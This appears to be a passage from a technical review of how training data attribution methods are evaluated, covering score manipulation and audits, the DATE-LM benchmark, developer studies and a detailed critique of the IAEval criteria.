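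Researchers used linear classifiers on top of a fixed image network and tried to move 50 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time, to first place in the attribution ranking. While losing at most three percentage points of accuracy, they succeeded for 64% of the examples on CIFAR-10, 88% on a dataset of pet photographs and 74% on Caltech-101, a set of images of everyday objects. Allowing larger losses raised the best result to 94%. Giving the chosen example more weight in training was never enough to put it first, so a developer is unlikely to do this by accident.

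Influence scores can also guide efforts to make a model fairer, and manipulating them changed a fairness measure of the resulting model by up to 16%. However, Yadav and colleagues prove that some examples have scores that no choice of model can change, so the risk varies by example.

Computing the gradients for this attack directly takes too much time and memory even for these linear classifiers, so the researchers devised a more efficient method. The attack may be much harder on a large network. A linear model also makes it easier for an auditor to catch a cruder fraud, in which the developer invents the scores. If the model has d features, each genuine score is a product of two vectors of length d, one for the training example and one for the query. A table of genuine scores therefore has a rank of at most about d, so about d of its columns determine all the others. An auditor who can submit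 slightly more than d queries can check this without seeing the training data, and invented scores would almost certainly fail.

The check doesn't detect a dishonestly trained model whose scores are genuine. Yadav and colleagues note that detecting such a model requires access to the training process or its logs. The check is also of little use for a large neural network. The vectors have as many entries as the model has parameters, and when there are more parameters than training examples, any table of scores meets the condition.

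Instability makes an auditor's job harder. If rankings change a lot between seeds, a developer could train several models honestly and publish the scores from whichever model gives the results it prefers, and an auditor who inspected that model would find nothing wrong. Fixing the seeds and the method's settings before training would prevent this selection. Basing payments on averages over several seeds would also help, because an auditor with access to the data could train a separate set of models and expect similar scores.

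## Usefulness for tasks and for people

An attribution method can be faithful, stable and hard to manipulate, yet not worth using. If a developer can find bad training data by sorting examples by loss, a method that computes a gradient for each example adds nothing for that purpose. A test of usefulness therefore needs to compare a method with the simpler tools people would otherwise use.

### Finding mislabelled examples

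Nguyen and colleagues describe the task of finding wrong labels as a common way to evaluate attribution methods. The tester takes a dataset with trusted labels, changes a random 10% of them and trains a model on the result. The method then ranks the training examples, and the tester checks them from the top, counting the changed labels. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 changed labels, checking the first 1,000 examples finds about 100 changed labels if the order is random and all 1,000 if it is perfect. The tester can also correct the labels found so far and retrain to see how much the model improves.

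This test usually has no query. The method ranks examples by self-influence, each example's influence on its own loss. The idea is that the rest of the data gives a wrong label little support, so the model fits it mainly because of the example itself. For Grad-Dot, self-influence is the squared length of the example's gradient. In logistic regression with two classes, if p is the probability that the model gives to the example's label,

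self-influence = (1 − p)² ‖x‖²

loss = −log p

Loss and self-influence both rise as p, the probability the model gives to an example's label, falls. If x has length 1, a mislabelled example with p = 0.05 has a loss of 3.0 and a self-influence of 0.90, while a correctly labelled one with p = 0.95 has a loss of 0.05 and a self-influence of 0.0025. If all inputs have the same length, the two rankings are identical, so Grad-Dot does exactly as well as sorting by loss. Even finding every mislabelled example would not show that the method can trace a prediction to its sources, because none of these scores connects a training example to a different query.

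Influence functions replace ‖x‖² with x·H⁻¹x, which is larger for unusual inputs. This can help find mislabelled examples, because an unusual example can pull the model towards its own wrong label and so have a low loss. But it also moves rare, correctly labelled examples up the ranking. A tester can show whether the extra factor is worth computing only by also reporting the result for the plain loss.

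Random label changes also make the task easier than real data cleaning. Annotators tend to confuse similar classes, and a husky labelled as a wolf stands out much less than one labelled as a lorry. Some tests do involve queries. For example, Li, Zhao and colleagues ranked noisy images by their estimated harm to predictions on trusted ones. Such tests are better evidence about attribution, but they still need the loss as a baseline.

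### A benchmark of three tasks

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for language models with three tasks: choosing training data, filtering out unsafe examples, and tracing facts. Every task has the same three stages. In the scoring stage, a method receives the training examples, a set of reference examples that serve as queries, and a model, and scores the training examples. The selection stage either takes the highest-scoring examples or samples at random with a preference for high scores. The evaluation stage either counts how many of the selected examples are correct or trains a model and measures how well it does.

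Keeping the selection stage the same for every method matters because earlier studies often added a step to diversify the selection only for the method they were proposing. Any improvement could have come from the diversity rather than the scores. Jiao and colleagues also publish their trained models, which saves other researchers much of the computation, and run a public leaderboard.

The benchmark includes several methods not yet described. LESS is Grad-Cos with a correction for how large each parameter's gradients usually are. DataInf is a faster approximation of influence functions. MATES takes a sample of the data, measures how much one training step on each example lowers the loss on the reference set, and trains a small model to predict the result for the rest. The benchmark also includes tools that don't estimate influence, such as BM25, representation similarity and classifiers made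 for the task.

### Choosing training data

For pretraining, Jiao and colleagues took a model with a billion parameters at two points in its training. They used each method to choose 100,000 passages from a pool of a million web texts, with a reference set of passages whose last word is hard to guess without the wider context. They then trained the model on the chosen passages for 200 steps. The table gives the model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks and the total computation for scoring and training relative to random selection.

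| Selection method | Accuracy, early in training | Accuracy, later in training | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.73% | 49.83% | 1× |
| BM25 | 47.49% | 50.26% | 1× |
| Representation similarity | 47.54% | 50.23% | 4.3× |
| Grad-Cos | 47.56% | 50.26% | 11× |
| MATES | 47.76% | 50.13% | 1.13× |
| Classifier for educational value | 47.73% | 50.63% | 1.07× |

Every method beat random selection by more than the variation between seeds, which was within 0.1 points. But BM25 did about as well as Grad-Cos with an eleventh of the computation, and the classifier, which only rates how educational a text is, did best later in training. The results were also sensitive to how much random noise the selection stage added to the scores, and some settings made a method worse than random selection. The table uses the best of four settings for each method, but a developer would not know in advance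 which setting was best.

The computation figures follow from the rule of thumb that training a model with N parameters takes about 6N arithmetic operations (FLOPs) per token, and running it takes about 2N. The pool is ten times as large as the selection, so running the model on the whole pool to get representations takes 20N operations per selected token, or 3.3 times the computation used for training. Adding the training brings the total to 4.3 times. Computing gradients takes 6N operations per pool token, so scoring with gradients takes ten times as much computation as training, and the total is 11 times.

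By the same arithmetic, training on the whole pool would take ten times the computation of training on the selection. Picking the best tenth with Grad-Cos and then training on it therefore takes more computation than training on everything. Gradient scores can be worthwhile if several training runs share them, or if a small model can choose data for a large one. Jiao and colleagues also suggest that methods that use the model could show larger benefits over a long run, because they can adapt to what the model still needs to learn, but their 200-step runs don't test this.

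For fine-tuning, each method selected 10,000 of 200,000 instruction examples to improve Llama-3.1-8B on one benchmark at a time. MMLU tests general knowledge, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and BBH tests difficult reasoning. RDS+ measures representation similarity using an average over all the tokens in a text, not just the last one.

| Selection method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
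| Random, average of three | 60.2% | 59.6% | 65.6% | 1× |
| BM25 | 59.5% | 60.2% | 62.5% | 1× |
| Representation similarity | 61.2% | 59.2% | 65.9% | 6× |
| RDS+ | 62.4% | 59.6% | 66.9% | 6× |
| Grad-Cos | 58.4% | 57.8% | 65.5% | 11× |
| LESS | 60.0% | 59.5% | 64.2% | 11× |

Both gradient methods scored below the random average on all three benchmarks. The three random selections differed by 1 to 1.5 points, so many of the gaps in the table could be due to chance. RDS+'s result on MMLU is more convincing because it was 1.5 points above the best random selection. BM25 ranked first on GSM8K and last on BBH, so a result on one benchmark is a poor basis for choosing a method. The comparison may be slightly unfair to LESS, because its original version uses three checkpoints and Jiao and colleagues used one to keep the amount of computation equal across methods.

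### Filtering out unsafe examples

In the filtering task, Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and fine-tuned models on the mixture. The reference set contained 10 to 30 other unsafe examples. They ran the test with three sources of unsafe examples and measured AUPRC. A random ranking would score below 0.01.

They then made the task harder by adding about 100 distractors, which are examples where a user makes an unsafe request and the assistant refuses. Developers often include such refusals to make a model safer, so filtering them out does harm. WildGuard and Llama Guard are language models trained to recognise unsafe text. They don't use the fine-tuned model, so their scores are the same in both halves of the table.

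| Method | Llama 1B, no refusals | Llama 1B, with refusals | Llama 8B, no refusals | Llama 8B, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard | 0.782 | 0.766 | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| Representation similarity | 0.759 | 0.597 | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.695 | 0.481 | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.686 | 0.510 | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 | – | – |
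| Grad-Dot | 0.550 | 0.302 | 0.371 | 0.234 |

Refusals barely affect the two classifiers but greatly reduce the scores of every method that uses the fine-tuned model. Classifiers are not always better, however, since OpenAI's moderation tool scored only 0.269 even without refusals.

These mistakes are harder to excuse than those in tests where unexpected examples might have influenced the model. Training on a refusal should make an unsafe answer less likely, so an accurate method should give the refusal a negative score. Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution methods are very sensitive to similarities in style, even when two texts differ in intent.

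The good results without refusals also depend on using reference examples with answers taken from the datasets. When Jiao and colleagues instead used unsafe answers that the model had written, the gradient methods dropped to chance on two of the three datasets. For LESS on a small model, the AUPRC on one of them fell from 1.000 to 0.002. Someone investigating a deployed model normally starts from the model's own answer, so testing with dataset answers makes the task look much easier than it is in practice.

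Jiao and colleagues also removed the 30 examples that each method ranked as most unsafe, retrained the model, and had GPT-4o rate its answers to unsafe requests. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, filtering with LESS led to a smaller share of answers with the worst rating than filtering with WildGuard, representation similarity or GradSafe (another gradient-based detector). Yet on the 8B model, representation similarity had identified the unsafe examples almost perfectly, with an AUPRC of 0.989 compared with 0.627 for LESS. So the examples that a person would call unsafe may not be the ones that contribute most to unsafe answers.

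The individual figures are very noisy, though. On one dataset, removing the examples chosen by representation similarity raised the share of worst-rated answers from 60% to 74%, although nearly all of those examples were unsafe. On another, the share was 22.7% after filtering with LESS, lower than the 32% for a model trained without any unsafe examples. The consistency of LESS across nine comparisons is better evidence than the size of any one difference. Jiao and colleagues retrained only on data without refusals, where LESS makes fewer mistakes.

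### Tracing facts after swapping the answers

Jiao and colleagues altered facts in the training data so that BM25 could rely less on shared words in fact tracing. They chose 20 answers, such as "Italy", and consistently replaced each with another name in half of the training examples that had it, so that the model might learn that caciocavallo cheese comes from Canada. They call this paraphrasing, although it swaps one name for another. They then asked new questions with the same true answer, such as where Pietro Ferrero died, and kept those to which the model always gave the swapped answer. The attribution method being tested has to find the altered examples that led to the mistake.

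The altered examples caused the mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B gave the swapped answer to 43.6% of the new questions, but to only 1.9% when trained without those examples. The table compares results for this model with those on FTRACE, the earlier benchmark of real facts. The last column gives the share of swapped answers that remained after removing the ten top-ranked examples for each altered answer and retraining.

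| Method | Recall at 50, FTRACE | Recall at 50, swapped facts | Swapped answers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.866 | 0.313 | 27.3% |
| Representation similarity | 0.370 | 0.625 | 20.2% |
| Grad-Cos | 0.257 | 0.626 | 1.0% |
| LESS | 0.036 | 0.491 | 23.0% |
| Grad-Dot | 0.013 | 0.226 | 32.5% |

BM25 went from far ahead to second from last. It can still match the word "Canada", but it has no way to tell an altered example from a true statement about Canada. Part of its fall comes from the measure. FTRACE had ten supporting examples per fact, while the new test has about 60 altered examples per answer, so if all of them count as correct, recall at 50 can't go much above 0.8. (Yu and colleagues' experiments with invented facts suggest that repetition and distractors also explain some of the disagreement between such benchmarks.)

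Jiao and colleagues report that attribution consistently outperforms the simpler tools on swapped facts. The best gradient method on each model did, but on the 8B model its lead over representation similarity was only 0.001, and Grad-Dot did worse than BM25. The retraining results are stronger evidence for attribution. Grad-Cos and representation similarity found the same number of altered examples in their top 50, but retraining without Grad-Cos's top ten eliminated almost all the swapped answers, while retraining without representation similarity's top ten left a fifth of them.

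The figures in the last column need a baseline. The questions were selected because the model always got them wrong in the expected way, so the rate before removal was 100%, and some of the fall would probably have occurred after any retraining. Removing ten random altered examples and retraining would show how much.

On FTRACE, LESS found only 3.6% of the supporting examples for the 8B model. Yet when the model was retrained without LESS's top ten examples, it answered 29.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 39.3% when it was retrained without BM25's top ten. LESS was therefore better at finding influential examples than at finding ones that state the fact.

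No method did best on all three tasks, and a tool that doesn't estimate influence often matched or beat the attribution methods. Jiao and colleagues therefore ask when attribution is necessary at all. Their results suggest that it depends on whether someone can describe in advance what to look for. This is possible for educational or unsafe text, which a classifier can then identify from the text alone. The swapped facts look like ordinary sentences, so a developer who notices a wrong answer but doesn't know its cause has more to gain from a method that uses the model.

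### Computation, storage and access

Some methods take longer to run than the training they analyse. In the filtering task, fine-tuning a model with a billion parameters took about four hours on one graphics processor. Scoring the data for Llama 1B took 1.25 hours with Grad-Dot or Grad-Cos, 2.5 with LESS, 10 with DataInf and 12 with EK-FAC. Jiao and colleagues left DataInf and EK-FAC out of the 8B tests because they needed too much memory and computation. The obstacle was mainly budget and software, since Ruis and colleagues applied EK-FAC to a model with 35 billion parameters, but a developer with equipment similar to Jiao's would face it too.

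The extra hours brought little improvement in these tests. For Llama 1B, EK-FAC scored lower than Grad-Cos at filtering, with or without refusals, and its recall on swapped facts was 0.485, compared with 0.584 for Grad-Cos. The cosine methods generally did better than those based on dot products, which fits the earlier evidence that a few examples with very large gradients can dominate a ranking. A curvature correction may help more when combined with similar protection against large gradients, as in LESS and TrackStar.

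Storage becomes a problem when many queries arrive over time. At two bytes per number, the full gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes, so gradients for 10,000 examples would take 160 terabytes. LESS compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers, which reduces the total to about 164 megabytes. Fine-tuning only a small set of add-on weights, as Jiao and colleagues did, also makes the gradients much smaller. A developer can avoid storing gradients by comparing each one with the query's and then discarding it, but every new query requires another pass through the training data.

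Lack of access can rule out a method regardless of how much compute it needs. BM25 and text classifiers need only the training texts. Representation similarity and gradient methods also need the model's weights, and the original version of LESS needs three checkpoints from the training run, which triples the gradient computation. A company that buys access to a model through an online service doesn't have the weights or checkpoints, and usually doesn't have the training data.

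### What developers want from an explanation

Benchmarks such as DATE-LM use tasks that researchers have chosen. Nguyen and colleagues instead interviewed six developers and four users of machine learning systems about their work in fields such as health care, recruitment and driverless vehicles. None had heard of training data attribution. The users took little interest in training data, and some had no time to investigate how a system worked. They mainly struggled to know when to trust it. The developers saw bad data as the usual cause of errors and spent much of their time on it, so Nguyen and colleagues concentrated on the developers.

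Interviewees differed on which training examples would be interesting. Some wanted faulty data, and others wanted examples similar to the one in question. One wanted examples near the boundary between classes, or ones the model was very confident about. Several of these needs don't require attribution. Comparing representations finds similar examples, and the model's probabilities identify confident and borderline ones.

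In the survey, 31 developers used a mock debugging tool. In one scenario an app had misidentified a bird, and in the other it had made a credit-scoring mistake. Participants could choose which change to the training data the tool should consider, how it should measure the effect, and how many training examples it should show, from one to ten. They submitted the settings they found most useful for understanding the error and explained their choices in writing.

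| Setting | Choices, both scenarios together |
|---|---|
| Change to the data | More weight 39%, removal 38%, new label 23% |
| Measure of the effect | Loss 48%, probability of the true class 26%, probability of the predicted class 26% |
| Number of examples | Ten 64%, five 16%, other numbers from three to nine 20%, one or two 0% |

The only statistically significant preference was for ten examples, which was the maximum, so some participants might have wanted more. Nobody chose the combination that most attribution research studies, which is how removing a single example affects the loss. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that needs differ and that tools should be flexible. The written answers support this, because participants chose a change to the data that fitted their own theory of the error. The numbers support it less strongly, since a survey of 31 people can easily miss a moderate preference.

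Participants often suspected that the training data lacked variety, and those who did wanted to collect more. Attribution methods can only score examples already in the dataset, so the tool gave existing examples extra weight as a stand-in for new ones. This at least indicates what kind of data might help. Participants also wanted to know whether fixing one error would make the model worse elsewhere, and some wanted to investigate similar errors as a group. An attribution method can address both requests by measuring a different behaviour, such as the average loss on a validation set or on the group of errors.

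The study measured what people preferred in a simulation and did not test whether it helped them. Some participants tried every setting and submitted the one that showed the largest performance improvement, so their choices may reflect those two models more than what developers need. Nguyen and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and social media, and they advise caution with the quantitative results.

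### When a convincing example is the wrong one

In practice, people can judge an explanation only by how plausible it looks. Plausibility has some value, because a developer who can't make sense of the evidence set is unlikely to act on it, however accurate the scores are. But plausibility and faithfulness don't always match. *View of Castel Gandolfo* looked like a source but had little influence. For a picture of giraffes, TRAK's captions about "a couple of animals" looked less relevant than the picture's nearest neighbours did, although TRAK's choices had more influence on average.

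Choosing an attribution method for its plausibility is most dangerous when the model has learned something wrong. Suppose a model detects pneumonia in X-rays partly by recognising the label that one hospital prints in the corner. For a new X-ray with that label, the most influential training images may have only the label in common with it, and a doctor would probably dismiss them as irrelevant. A method that showed similar-looking lungs with pneumonia would be more convincing, but it would hide the fault.

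Plausibility, one of IAEval's four criteria, therefore shouldn't compensate for poor faithfulness. It is more useful for choosing how to present scores that have already passed a retraining test. *AIDE* (Nematov, 2024), for example, starts from influential training examples and selects different ones depending on whether the user wants to understand a correct prediction, investigate a wrong one or clarify an ambiguous one. It includes examples that oppose the prediction and avoids near-duplicates. Another option is to show the counterfactuals themselves. *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) reproduces a generated image from Dai and Gifford's study next to the versions that the generator would have made with each of 744 artists left out in turn, so a viewer can see how much each artist mattered.

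In music, who gets paid can depend on whether attribution is based on resemblance or influence. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) distinguishes between estimating a training work's influence, searching for works that resemble the output, and recording which music went into a particular generation. Barnett, Flores Garcia and Pardo (2024) developed a method for finding training music that closely matches a generated piece and checked it in a listening study. Listeners are the right judges of whether two pieces sound alike, but they can't hear whether the model would have produced the same output without the training piece.

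*ARIA* (2026) found that attribution methods for music can rank training segments almost identically whatever the query. A listener shown the top-ranked segments for one generated piece might find them reasonable, and would notice the problem only by comparing them with those for other pieces. Each influence score also combines all aspects of the music into one number, while a musician may want to know which aspect of a piece came from which song.

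The AI-tribution study of music generation (2026) had 26 participants, but its attributions were staged rather than produced by a working attribution method. Such a design can help show how people react to credits for training music, but not whether a method credits the right works or how people would react to a real method's mistakes.

### Do people make better decisions?

People can be satisfied with a plausible but wrong explanation, so their satisfaction is poor evidence that it improves their decisions. No published experiment seems to show that people decide better with instance attribution than with a simpler tool. Nguyen and colleagues measured preferences, and DATE-LM measures the results of automatic selection, which involves no human decisions.

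Anik and Bunt gave 39 people information about the training data of an automated hiring system, either as a narrative or as questions and answers, and asked them to critique the system. The format affected how accurate the critiques were and how useful people found the information. But the study compared only these two formats, and the information described the whole dataset, not the examples behind a particular prediction.

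A direct experiment would give developers a model with a planted fault, such as the X-ray model's reliance on a printed label, and ask them to find and fix it. Some would see the top-ranked examples from an attribution method, some the nearest neighbours by representation similarity, some the examples with the highest loss, and some no examples. The experiment would measure how many developers identify the fault, how long they take, and how well the repaired model performs on new data. Some trials should use deliberately misleading examples, because a tool that helps when it is right can still do harm if people trust it equally when it is wrong.

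## IAEval: four criteria applied to the same methods

Most of the tests so far come from separate studies with different models, data and methods, which makes their results hard to combine. In IAEval, Gu and colleagues apply four criteria from feature attribution research (sufficiency, completeness, stability and plausibility) to the same three methods on the same data. They call it the first systematic and comprehensive evaluation scheme for instance attribution. Hanawa and colleagues had already combined a randomisation test with two class tests, but IAEval is broader.

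### Models, data and queries

Gu and colleagues fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on two English and two Chinese datasets. The English datasets are SST-2, with 67,349 training examples, and MNLI, with 392,702. The Chinese datasets are ChnSentiCorp, with 9,600 texts labeled positive or negative, and LCQMC, with 238,766 pairs of questions. For LCQMC, the model judges whether the two questions in each pair mean the same thing.

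The three methods are feature similarity (the cosine version of representation similarity), gradient similarity (Grad-Cos, computed here for the final layer only) and representer point selection.

RoBERTa can label many texts correctly after very little training, and Gu and colleagues reasoned that evidence for such easy queries would mean little. To exclude them, they fine-tuned five models, each on 100 random training examples, and discarded every validation example that at least four of the five labeled correctly. They drew 100 queries per dataset from the rest, repeated all experiments with five seeds, and averaged the results.

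### The four measures

An evidence set is sufficient if a model trained on it alone makes the same prediction as the full model. For each query t, the tester trains a new model on the 100 top-ranked examples. If ŷₜ is the label this model predicts, ỹₜ the full model's label and m the number of queries, then

S% = (100/m) × Σₜ 1[ŷₜ = ỹₜ]

where 1[…] is 1 if the two labels match and 0 otherwise. IAEval also measures how far the two models' probabilities differ.

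An evidence set is complete if the data left outside it no longer supports the prediction. To measure this, the tester ranks the whole training set for a query and cuts the ranking into N equal pieces. The last ten examples of each piece, plus the ten at the very top of the ranking, give N + 1 small training sets. The tester trains a model on each and computes S% at each point, from S₁ at the top to S at N + 1 at the bottom. C% is the largest gap between the average above a dividing point and the average below it:

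C% = max over n of [ (S₁ + … + Sₙ)/n − (Sₙ₊₁ + … + S_N₊₁)/(N + 1 − n) ]

Suppose N is 4 and the five values are 100, 90, 20, 10 and 0. Splitting them after the second value gives the largest difference between the two averages, 95 − 10 = 85, so C% is 85. With a perfect ranking, the values would stay at 100% down to some point and at 0% from there on.

Stability means here that similar queries get similar evidence. The tester uses a separate sentence-embedding model to find the P most similar pairs among the queries and compares their evidence sets, E(t₁) and E(t₂):

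O% = (100/P) × Σ |E(t₁) ∩ E(t₂)| / |E(t₁)|, summed over the P pairs

Gu and colleagues used 100 pairs of queries and the top 1,000 examples for each query. If the two sets share 103 examples, the pair's overlap is 10.3%. For each pair, they also computed the rank correlation between the two queries' scores on a fixed sample of 1,000 training examples.

IAEval measures plausibility using similarity in place of human judgements. One measure is the average cosine similarity between the sentence embeddings of the query and its top 1,000 examples. The other is the edit distance between their grammatical structures, where lower is better.

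### Results

The last column of the table comes from a separate check on the whole scheme. Gu and colleagues drew 500 validation examples from each dataset and pooled the top ten training examples for each, which gave 5,000 examples including duplicates. They fine-tuned one model on this pool and measured its accuracy on the 500 validation examples.

| Dataset | Method | S% | C% | O% | Rank correlation | Cosine to query | Accuracy, pooled evidence |
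|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Feature similarity | 98.6 | 91.7 | 10.33 | 0.048 | 0.305 | 91.6% |
| SST-2 | Gradient similarity | 99.8 | 87.7 | 10.34 | 0.030 | 0.304 | 92.6% |
| SST-2 | Representer points | 99.0 | 69.5 | 65.95 | 0.040 | 0.145 | 45.0% |
| MNLI | Feature similarity | 98.4 | 90.6 | 0.31 | 0.029 | 0.156 | 80.8% |
| MNLI | Gradient similarity | 98.2 | 87.6 | 0.04 | 0.027 | 0.153 | 79.2% |
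| MNLI | Representer points | 98.4 | 92.6 | 31.78 | 0.031 | 0.129 | 31.8% |
| ChnSentiCorp | Feature similarity | 100 | 90.6 | 30.53 | 0.028 | 0.611 | 92.8% |
| ChnSentiCorp | Gradient similarity | 100 | 88.6 | 30.68 | 0.025 | 0.611 | 92.2% |
| ChnSentiCorp | Representer points | 93.0 | 58.5 | 57.40 | 0.033 | 0.575 | 38.0% |
| LCQMC | Feature similarity | 97.8 | 75.0 | 1.20 | 0.040 | 0.406 | 84.8% |
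| LCQMC | Gradient similarity | 98.0 | 64.1 | 1.20 | 0.038 | 0.406 | 84.6% |
| LCQMC | Representer points | 65.0 | 30.4 | 44.03 | 0.032 | 0.365 | 50.4% |

On SST-2, sufficiency is between 98.6% and 99.8% for all three methods, too close to distinguish them, but representer points do far worse on completeness. In the pooled test, models trained on representer-point evidence averaged 41.3% accuracy over the four datasets, compared with 87.5% for feature similarity, 87.1% for gradient similarity and 90.2% for training on all the data. Gu and colleagues conclude that feature similarity is the best of the three and that gradient similarity is weaker in completeness and stability. The stability claim is based on rank correlations that are all below 0.05, too low for any of the methods to count as stable.

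Feature and gradient similarity get almost the same results on the three datasets with two classes, because their scores there differ at most in sign. As with Grad-Cos earlier, the cosine between two final-layer gradients is the cosine between the representations times the cosine between the residuals. If the model gives the first class a probability of p, the residual is (p − 1, 1 − p) for an example labelled with the first class and (p, −p) for one labelled with the second. Residuals therefore point in the same direction when two examples share a label and in opposite directions when they don't. Gradient similarity is then feature similarity with the sign reversed for training examples that carry the other label. So on every dataset except MNLI, which has three classes, IAEval compares representer points with nearly a single alternative method.

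### Why representer points kept returning the same examples

Representer points have a far higher overlap than the other methods, for instance 65.95% against about 10% on SST-2. Gu and colleagues looked at how the score works because the method combined this apparently excellent stability with poor results on LCQMC, where its sufficiency was low and its completeness curve did not have the expected shape.

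Leaving out constants, the score is the slope of the training example's loss with respect to the model's raw output, times the dot product of the training example's and query's representations. A training example's slope is the same for every query. On LCQMC, the dot products were mostly in the hundreds, while the slopes ranged over several orders of magnitude. Most slopes were around 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁷, but 8,797 training examples, or 3.7%, had slopes around 10⁻⁶. A relevant training example with a slope of 10⁻⁸ and a dot product of 500 would score 5 × 10⁻⁶, while a less relevant one with a slope of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and a dot product of 100 would score 5 × 10⁻⁴, a hundred times as much. The examples with the steepest slopes made up 98% of the top 1,000.

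Gu and colleagues then checked the labels of 100 of these steep examples and found that 26% were wrong, compared with 5% of 100 random training examples. That difference is too large to be chance, but about three quarters of the steep examples had correct labels, so wrong labels can only be part of the reason for the poor results. The lack of variety probably matters too, since the pool of 5,000 keeps duplicates and may contain few distinct examples.

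They argue that a single criterion would have given only a partial explanation. This is only partly supported, because other researchers had already found the problem with simpler checks. Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, compared the evidence for four CIFAR-10 images with the same predicted class. Representer points gave all four the same top three training images in the same order. Sui and colleagues traced this to the same slope term and proposed a version with a curvature correction, which gave the four images different evidence.

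A year earlier, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, had found a similar problem in influence functions. They collected the top five training images for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 queries, and only 4,869 of the 50,000 images were distinct. The model gave the correct labels of these distinct images an average probability of 0.511, so many were outliers or mislabelled. Gu and colleagues noticed the problem with the help of several criteria, but one well-chosen measure would have been enough.

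Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, describe the general pattern. Many popular methods have the form

score(z, q) = α(z) × K(z, q)

where α(z) is the training example's overall importance, whatever the query, and K(z, q) is its similarity to the query. If α varies much more than K, every query gets nearly the same ranking. Feature similarity avoids this because its α is 1 for every example. Barshan and colleagues reduce the problem in influence functions with relative influence, which divides an example's influence on the query by the square root of its influence on itself. With this change, the number of distinct images rose from 4,869 to 26,430 and the average probability to 0.928.

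Repeated examples are not always a mistake, however. For each of 100 MNIST queries, Barshan and colleagues removed the top example and retrained the model. Removing the ordinary influence function's top examples changed the model's parameters and training losses about ten times as much as removing the corrected version's. The repeated examples did affect the model widely. They explain a single prediction poorly, but a developer who wants to repair the data should look at them.

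Gu and colleagues accordingly suggest using representer points to check annotations. When Yeh and colleagues introduced the method, they reversed 40% of the labels in a set of car and horse images and checked the images in order of the size of α. They found about as many wrong labels this way as with influence functions. But for the usual classification loss, the slope for the labelled class is p − 1, where p is the probability of the label, so sorting by the size of α gives the same order as sorting by loss.

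### Sufficiency and the missing same-label control

If all 100 examples in an evidence set are labelled "positive", a model trained on them will answer "positive" to everything. It will agree with the full model whenever the full model predicted "positive", even if the examples are otherwise unrelated to the query. A tester can check for this by training on 100 random examples with the predicted label. Gu and colleagues report neither this control nor the mix of labels in the evidence sets.

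All three methods strongly tend to select training examples that share a single label. A fine-tuned classifier gives texts of the same class similar representations, so a query's nearest neighbours mostly share its predicted label. Gradient similarity also counts close neighbours with a different label against the prediction. For representer points, the weight α is positive only for training examples with the predicted label, so if the dot products are positive, only those examples can have positive scores.

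The MNLI results fit this explanation. Each evidence set of representer points led to the full model's label 98.4% of the time, but the model trained on the pooled evidence was right only 31.8% of the time, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing among three classes. One would expect this gap if each set taught only its own label and not the task. The probabilities also suggest this. Models trained on the evidence gave the predicted label a probability at least 0.48 lower on average than the full model did, so theirs averaged at most about 0.52. A mild general preference for one label would produce such a figure, although weak but real evidence could too.

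Other results suggest that even the two better methods choose examples by little more than their label. On LCQMC, the average cosine between the query and the examples selected by feature similarity was 0.410 for the top ten and 0.406 for the top 1,000. If the method were finding the most relevant questions, the top ten should be noticeably closer to the query than the next several hundred. The nearly equal values suggest that the model's representations mainly separate the classes.

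The baseline in IAEval makes sufficiency look more informative than it is. Models trained on 100 random examples agreed with the full model on only 28% of the SST-2 queries, and Gu and colleagues take the gap between 28% and almost 100% as a sign that the measure works. But SST-2 has two classes, so random guessing would give 50%. The baseline is lower because they kept only queries that models trained on 100 random examples often got wrong, then used the same kind of model as the baseline.

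A same-label control would probably also score close to 100%, leaving no room for any method to do better. A more informative test would train the model on equal numbers of the top-ranked examples within each class and compare the result with training on random sets of the same composition. The model then couldn't succeed by always giving one answer.

### What a high score means on the other measures

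Completeness has the same weakness. The label-only rule that would pass the identical class test ranks all training examples with the predicted label first. A model trained on ten examples from the upper part of this ranking would predict that label, and one trained on ten from the lower part would not, so the rule would score close to 100 on C%. On a dataset with two equally common labels, the drop would come halfway down the ranking, so the "complete" evidence set would be half the training data. For SST-2 that is more than 33,000 texts, of which a user sees perhaps ten.

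C% also doesn't test completeness as defined. That would require removing the top-ranked examples and checking whether the remaining data still supports the prediction. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues removed the top 50 examples from SST-2, the model's confidence barely fell. In a large dataset with many similar texts, almost no short evidence set can be complete in this sense. C% avoids this difficulty by training on ten examples at a time, but it then measures how cleanly the ranking separates examples that push towards the label from those that push away from it.

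The overlap values are hard to interpret without a chance baseline. Two random sets of 1,000 examples would share about 1.5% of their members on SST-2, 0.25% on MNLI, 10.4% on ChnSentiCorp and 0.42% on LCQMC. Feature similarity's overlap is about three times chance on both ChnSentiCorp (30.53%) and LCQMC (1.20%). On MNLI, its 0.31% is barely above chance, and gradient similarity's 0.04% is below it. With evidence sets of 100 examples, which are closer to what a person might read, feature similarity's overlap on LCQMC falls to 0.04%, the chance level for sets of that size.

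This could mean that the method is unstable for similar queries, or that the queries were not very similar. One hundred queries form 4,950 pairs, and the closest 100 of these may still be about different subjects. Paraphrases of the same text would make a better test. Some close pairs may also have different predicted labels, and a good method should return different evidence for those.

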